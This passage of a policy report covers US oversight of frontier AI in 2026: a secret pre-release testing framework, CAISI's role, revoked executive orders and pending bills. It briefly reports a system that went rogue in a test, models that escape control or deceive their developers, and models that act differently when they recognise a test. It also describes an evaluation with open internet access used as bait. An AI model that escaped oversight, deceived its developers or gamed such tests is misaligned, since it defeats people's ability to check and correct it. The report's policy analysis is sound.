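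The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government gave it 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed very little. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early December there was no sign that the White House had published the framework.

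It is also unclear which models have gone through the framework's process. The cases of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 all came before the framework was ready. They show that the government can change a launch, but not how the finished process works.

Allied governments had reason to wonder whether they would get access to new models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. But on December 1 the institute published test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute's report shows that a government can tell the public how dangerous a model is without publishing instructions for an attack.

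### How much of this is human oversight

Testing before release is external checking. It doesn't provide anyone to watch the model or review its decisions once customers are using it. A new tool or jailbreak could also make an approved model more dangerous a month later, as the Amazon report showed for Fable 5. CAISI's agreements allow tests after release, but the June order covers only the period before it.

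Section 3 of the 2026 order is also narrower than Biden's 2023 reporting rules. It mentions only cyber capabilities, while Biden's rules listed models evading human control as a separate risk alongside cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot rule out that the classified benchmarks cover loss of control, but the order does not require it.

A cyber test is still partly relevant, because a model that can't break into a computer network will find it hard to escape from one. But the test measures what a model can do when asked to attack, and loss of control depends on what it does without being asked. To test that, an evaluator might give a model a routine accounting task on a network where internet access has been left open, and see whether the model uses it. The evaluator would also have to check whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

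CAISI is better placed to test models for loss of control than the order suggests. The Action Plan gave it a part in research on control, and its agreements allow research as well as testing. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment research on OpenAI's language models. Its guidance on incidents during training deals with a closely related problem. But no public CAISI report shows that it tests new American models for loss of control before release, and since June it has not published the reports that might show this.

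For now the government seems to learn of such problems mainly from the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during a test. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. In September the companies agreed to monitor their own models' alignment and hire outside auditors, but the agreement gives government testers no role in either.

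### Delay, secrecy and the power to block

Developers mainly object to delay. OpenAI said a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release models, and complained that companies and officials were acting before clear standards existed. GPT-5.6 appeared 17 days after Fable 5, so a company that waited 30 days could easily lose its lead to a competitor that did not. Delay can also hurt security, since the people who defend computer networks need the best models too. BGR, whose clients include businesses, still called the voluntary framework a workable starting point, but acknowledged that some would dispute the 30-day period.

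Critics from several political camps object to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public will not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasons for a decision. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. This is a particular concern for smaller developers, who may learn the rules only when a model is nearly finished, while a large company that already knows them can plan its launch around them.

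The government has a good reason to hide its test questions and any unfixed flaws, but that reason doesn't extend to its rules for choosing partners or the steps in a review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. To fix this, it recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. Their staff can already handle classified material, and they don't depend on developers for money, but another reviewer would add delay, which companies dislike.

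Other critics worry that the testers can't block a release. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor other federal officials have to act on CAISI's findings. If CAISI found that a new model deceived its operators, the developer could still release the model on schedule.

Yet the Fable 5 case showed that the government can take a model off the market within hours when senior officials want to. The officials who hold this power don't run the tests, and they used it without publishing a standard or, by most accounts, giving much weight to the testers' findings. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set in law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

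Members of Congress proposed two bills in July 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model. A separate bill, from six House members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The bills would work better together, because officials need good evidence to order a halt, and an audit does little if nobody can act on a bad result.

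## What survives a change of president

CAISI's testing agreements survived the handover from Biden to Trump, but developers' duty to report on powerful models ended on Trump's first day. Executive orders and other presidential directives stay in force until a later president revokes them, unless the text sets an end date. A new president therefore inherits them and has to decide which to end.

### The revocations of 2025

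On January 20, 2025, Trump signed EO 14148, which revoked a long list of Biden's orders and memoranda, including his AI order, EO 14110. Trump justified the revocations by citing diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, and did not mention AI.

The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not undo what officials had already done under them. M-24-10, for example, still bound civilian agencies, partly because Congress had also told OMB to issue such a memo. Three days later, Trump addressed these earlier actions in EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under EO 14110 and identify anything that might conflict with a policy of "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions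 where the law allowed, or propose doing so, and provide "all available exemptions" until the changes were made. M-24-10 therefore remained binding that winter, but the White House had told agencies to look for ways to avoid applying any part of it that the reviewers objected to.

EO 14179 also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos. OMB published the replacements on April 3, ten days late. It could finish in 70 days largely because it kept much of the original memos' structure.

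The Commerce Department's reporting rule for developers might have lasted longer if the department had finished it. To repeal a final regulation, an agency normally has to propose the repeal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. Commerce could stop working on this rule without taking those steps because it was only a proposal.

### Why NSM-25 lasted until June 2026

Trump revoked a first batch of Biden's actions in EO 14148 but left NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, in place. He gave the national security adviser 45 days, until March 6, 2025, to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend which to rescind. The adviser's view of NSM-25 does not appear to be public. In March Trump revoked a second batch of Biden's actions in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, and again did not revoke NSM-25.

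NSM-25 remained binding for the next 15 months, but it was unclear how fully it applied. Biden had called for such a memorandum in EO 14110, so the instruction to offer exemptions arguably covered it as well. The companion framework also took some of its high-impact uses from the list in M-24-10. OMB replaced that list with a shorter one in April 2025, so some uses may have dropped out of the framework without anyone amending it.

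The White House doesn't seem to have explained the delay. One plausible reason is that much of NSM-25 was about adopting AI faster, which Trump also wanted. The dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 may then have given him a new reason to act.

### How long each rule lasted

For rules still in force, the table counts the days up to December 1, 2026.

| Rule | Start | End | What ended it | Days in force |
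|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, first version | Nov 21, 2012 | Jan 25, 2023 | The Pentagon's revision | 3,717 |
| EO 13960 | Dec 3, 2020 | | | 2,189 so far |
| Directive 3000.09, revised | Jan 25, 2023 | | No public replacement yet | 1,406 so far |
| EO 14110 | Oct 30, 2023 | Jan 20, 2025 | EO 14148 | 448 |
| M-24-10 | Mar 28, 2024 | Apr 3, 2025 | M-25-21 | 371 |
| M-24-18 | Sep 24, 2024 | Apr 3, 2025 | M-25-22 | 191 |
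| NSM-25 | Oct 24, 2024 | Jun 5, 2026 | NSPM-11 | 589 |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Apr 3, 2025 | | | 607 so far |
| EO 14409 | Jun 2, 2026 | | | 182 so far |
| NSPM-11 | Jun 5, 2026 | | | 179 so far |

The Biden rules had less time to work than these totals suggest, because agencies first had months to prepare. The minimum practices in M-24-10 were compulsory for 123 days, only the first 50 of them under Biden, and most of the covered systems had extensions. The contract terms in M-24-18 applied to new solicitations for less than two weeks. The national security framework's practices lasted longer. They took effect three months after Biden left office and stayed in force for about 409 days under Trump.

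Biden also started late, signing EO 14110 more than two-thirds of the way through his term. OMB then took five months to issue M-24-10, and agencies had another eight months to comply. Trump's second administration issued its memos in its eleventh week. If OMB keeps M-25-21 unchanged, agencies will have worked under all its practices for almost three years by the time the next president takes office in January 2029.

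### What the statutes require, and for how long

Congress can make a rule harder to end by putting it into law. The main laws behind agencies' AI rules are the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and parts of the yearly defense authorization acts.

| Duty | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB must issue a memo on agencies' AI and update it every two years | AI in Government Act | In force into the 2030s |
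| Agencies must publish a plan within 180 days of each version, or declare that they don't use AI | AI in Government Act | In force |
| The General Services Administration must run a center to help agencies with AI | AI in Government Act | Expired December 27, 2025 |
| Agencies must keep an inventory of their AI uses | Advancing American AI Act | Expires around the end of 2027 |
| The Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09 | Defense authorization act | In force |
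| The Pentagon must report yearly on lethal autonomous weapons | Defense authorization act | Runs through 2029 |

The bill that Congress considered limited the center to five years, and Congress does not appear to have extended that limit. If M-25-21 counts as the first update of OMB's memo, the next update is due by March 2028, ten months before Trump's term ends.

These laws require OMB to have a memo on AI but leave most of its content to the president's appointees. Neither AI act gives people a right to human review when an agency stops their benefits. A future OMB director could probably drop several of the seven minimum practices without violating either act.

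OMB has also missed a statutory deadline without obvious consequences. Congress gave it 270 days, until September 2021, to issue the first memo. ExecutiveGov reported that Senator Rob Portman was still urging OMB to act almost two years after the law passed. OMB issued the memo, M-24-10, two and a half years late.

EO 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, still appears to be in force. Biden did not revoke it, and Trump had no need to revoke his own order. OMB cited it in its instructions for the 2025 inventory of agency AI uses, and GAO included it in a review of current AI requirements for agencies. The order will matter more when the statutory requirement for an inventory expires. Unless Congress renews that requirement, the yearly inventory will then depend on EO 13960 and OMB's memo, and a president could end both.

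### Bipartisan support, contracts and habit

Directive 3000.09, the longest-lasting rule in the table, has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since Obama's presidency. This standard suits officials of both parties because it keeps commanders responsible without banning any class of weapon. A stricter rule would have given more protection but might not have lasted through four presidencies.

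Contracts and agreements can also remain in force after the policy that produced them ends, as CAISI's testing agreements did. If the next administration withdraws GSA's clause on buying language models, contracts that already contain it will normally keep it until they expire or the parties change them. If OpenAI reads its Pentagon contract correctly, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 could continue to apply under that contract even after the Pentagon replaces the directive.

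Some rules last because agencies have built routines around them. By the time OMB rewrote its memos in 2025, agencies had already hired staff and written procedures for much of what it kept. But agencies can lose these routines when experienced staff leave.

CAISI is less secure because, as FedScoop points out, Congress has not formally authorized it. The commerce secretary was able to rename it in 2025 and could probably also merge it into another office.

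### Whether states can fill the gaps

States can replace some of what a president revokes. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in EO 14110. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, including some in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. This reporting requirement partly replaces the federal one that ended in January 2025.

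*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones based on what companies already do had become law. States may therefore find it easier to keep requirements for reporting and published safety plans than to add a power to block dangerous models.

States can do little about the rest of the federal rules. A state generally cannot regulate how a federal agency does its work, so it could not make the Social Security Administration tell a claimant that software had flagged her file. It has no authority over autonomous weapons either. But it can regulate its own agencies, including the unemployment insurance offices that OMB's memos don't cover.

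Trump has tried to limit the states' power to regulate AI. In EO 14365, signed in December 2025, he set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Only a court or Congress can cancel a state law, so in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that would override many state AI laws. Under the December order, the proposal was to leave in place states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

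### Federal bills in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on the oversight of frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

The broadest House proposal was the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would have protected whistleblowers and put CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The law firm warned that the draft's three-year freeze could block all three state laws on frontier developers.

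LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted a narrower override of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. Under the draft, Congress would remove the states' rules and rely on federal officials to enforce the new ones. If a later administration lost interest in enforcing them, there might be nobody else to step in.

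In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Larger developers would have greater duties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block a model's release, though it too would override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

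These proposals mainly concern developers, but two bills from the previous Congress would have dealt with agencies' own use of AI. One, covered in *House Report 118-905*, would have written AI governance into the federal code, and the other, the *PREPARED for AI Act*, would have regulated how agencies buy and use AI. Neither became law, so the right to a human review under M-25-21 still depends on OMB.

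All pending bills die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take control. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants a select committee on AI. He also suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors by themselves, to keep AI from advancing beyond human control. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

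Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least 11 Republican votes to override a veto if every senator voted. They may have a better chance if they attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass each year, such as the defense authorization act. Even without a new law, committee chairs can call AI executives to testify under oath, which would produce some of the information the 2023 reporting duty was meant to provide.

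### The case for rules that are easy to change

Presidents need to be able to change the previous administration's AI policy if they are to carry out the will of the voters. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump repealed it. Voters who disliked the repeal could elect someone who would restore the order. A Reuters poll in October 2026 suggested that many voters did dislike the result. Most thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulation.

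Flexibility also helps because the technology changes quickly. DeepSeek's efficient training, for example, showed that Biden's compute threshold could become outdated. Officials can revise such a threshold in weeks, but Congress might leave it in place for a decade.

Policy reversals burden agencies first. In the invented example of the woman whose benefit payment was held up by a fraud tool, the agency would have spent 2024 designing letters to tell claimants about the tool. OMB dropped the notice requirement four months after it took effect. The agency would then have written a new compliance plan by September 2025, and reclassified the tool and redone its paperwork by April 2026. If a president restored the notice requirement in 2029, the agency would have to start again. A manager who expects such reversals has a good reason to delay complying, so people who deal with the agency lose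 protection before a repeal as well as after it.

Uncertainty was probably a bigger burden for developers than paperwork. Between October 2023 and June 2026 they faced a compulsory reporting duty, then none, then a voluntary testing framework with secret terms. During that last change, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. A company cannot plan a launch around rules like these, and one that invested heavily in compliance may find that a less careful competitor has lost nothing.

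The democratic argument doesn't favor executive action alone, either, because voters also elect Congress, and a statute needs support from more people than one president and a few advisers. It would make sense for Congress to write into law the protections that don't depend on the state of the technology: telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them, letting them appeal to a person with the power to change it, and requiring developers to report serious incidents. Agencies could keep setting thresholds and testing methods, which need frequent revision. Congress would also have to make the protections enforceable, for example by giving claimants the right to sue when an agency doesn't provide the appeal. Otherwise an agency could ignore the law for years, as OMB did with the deadline for its first memo.
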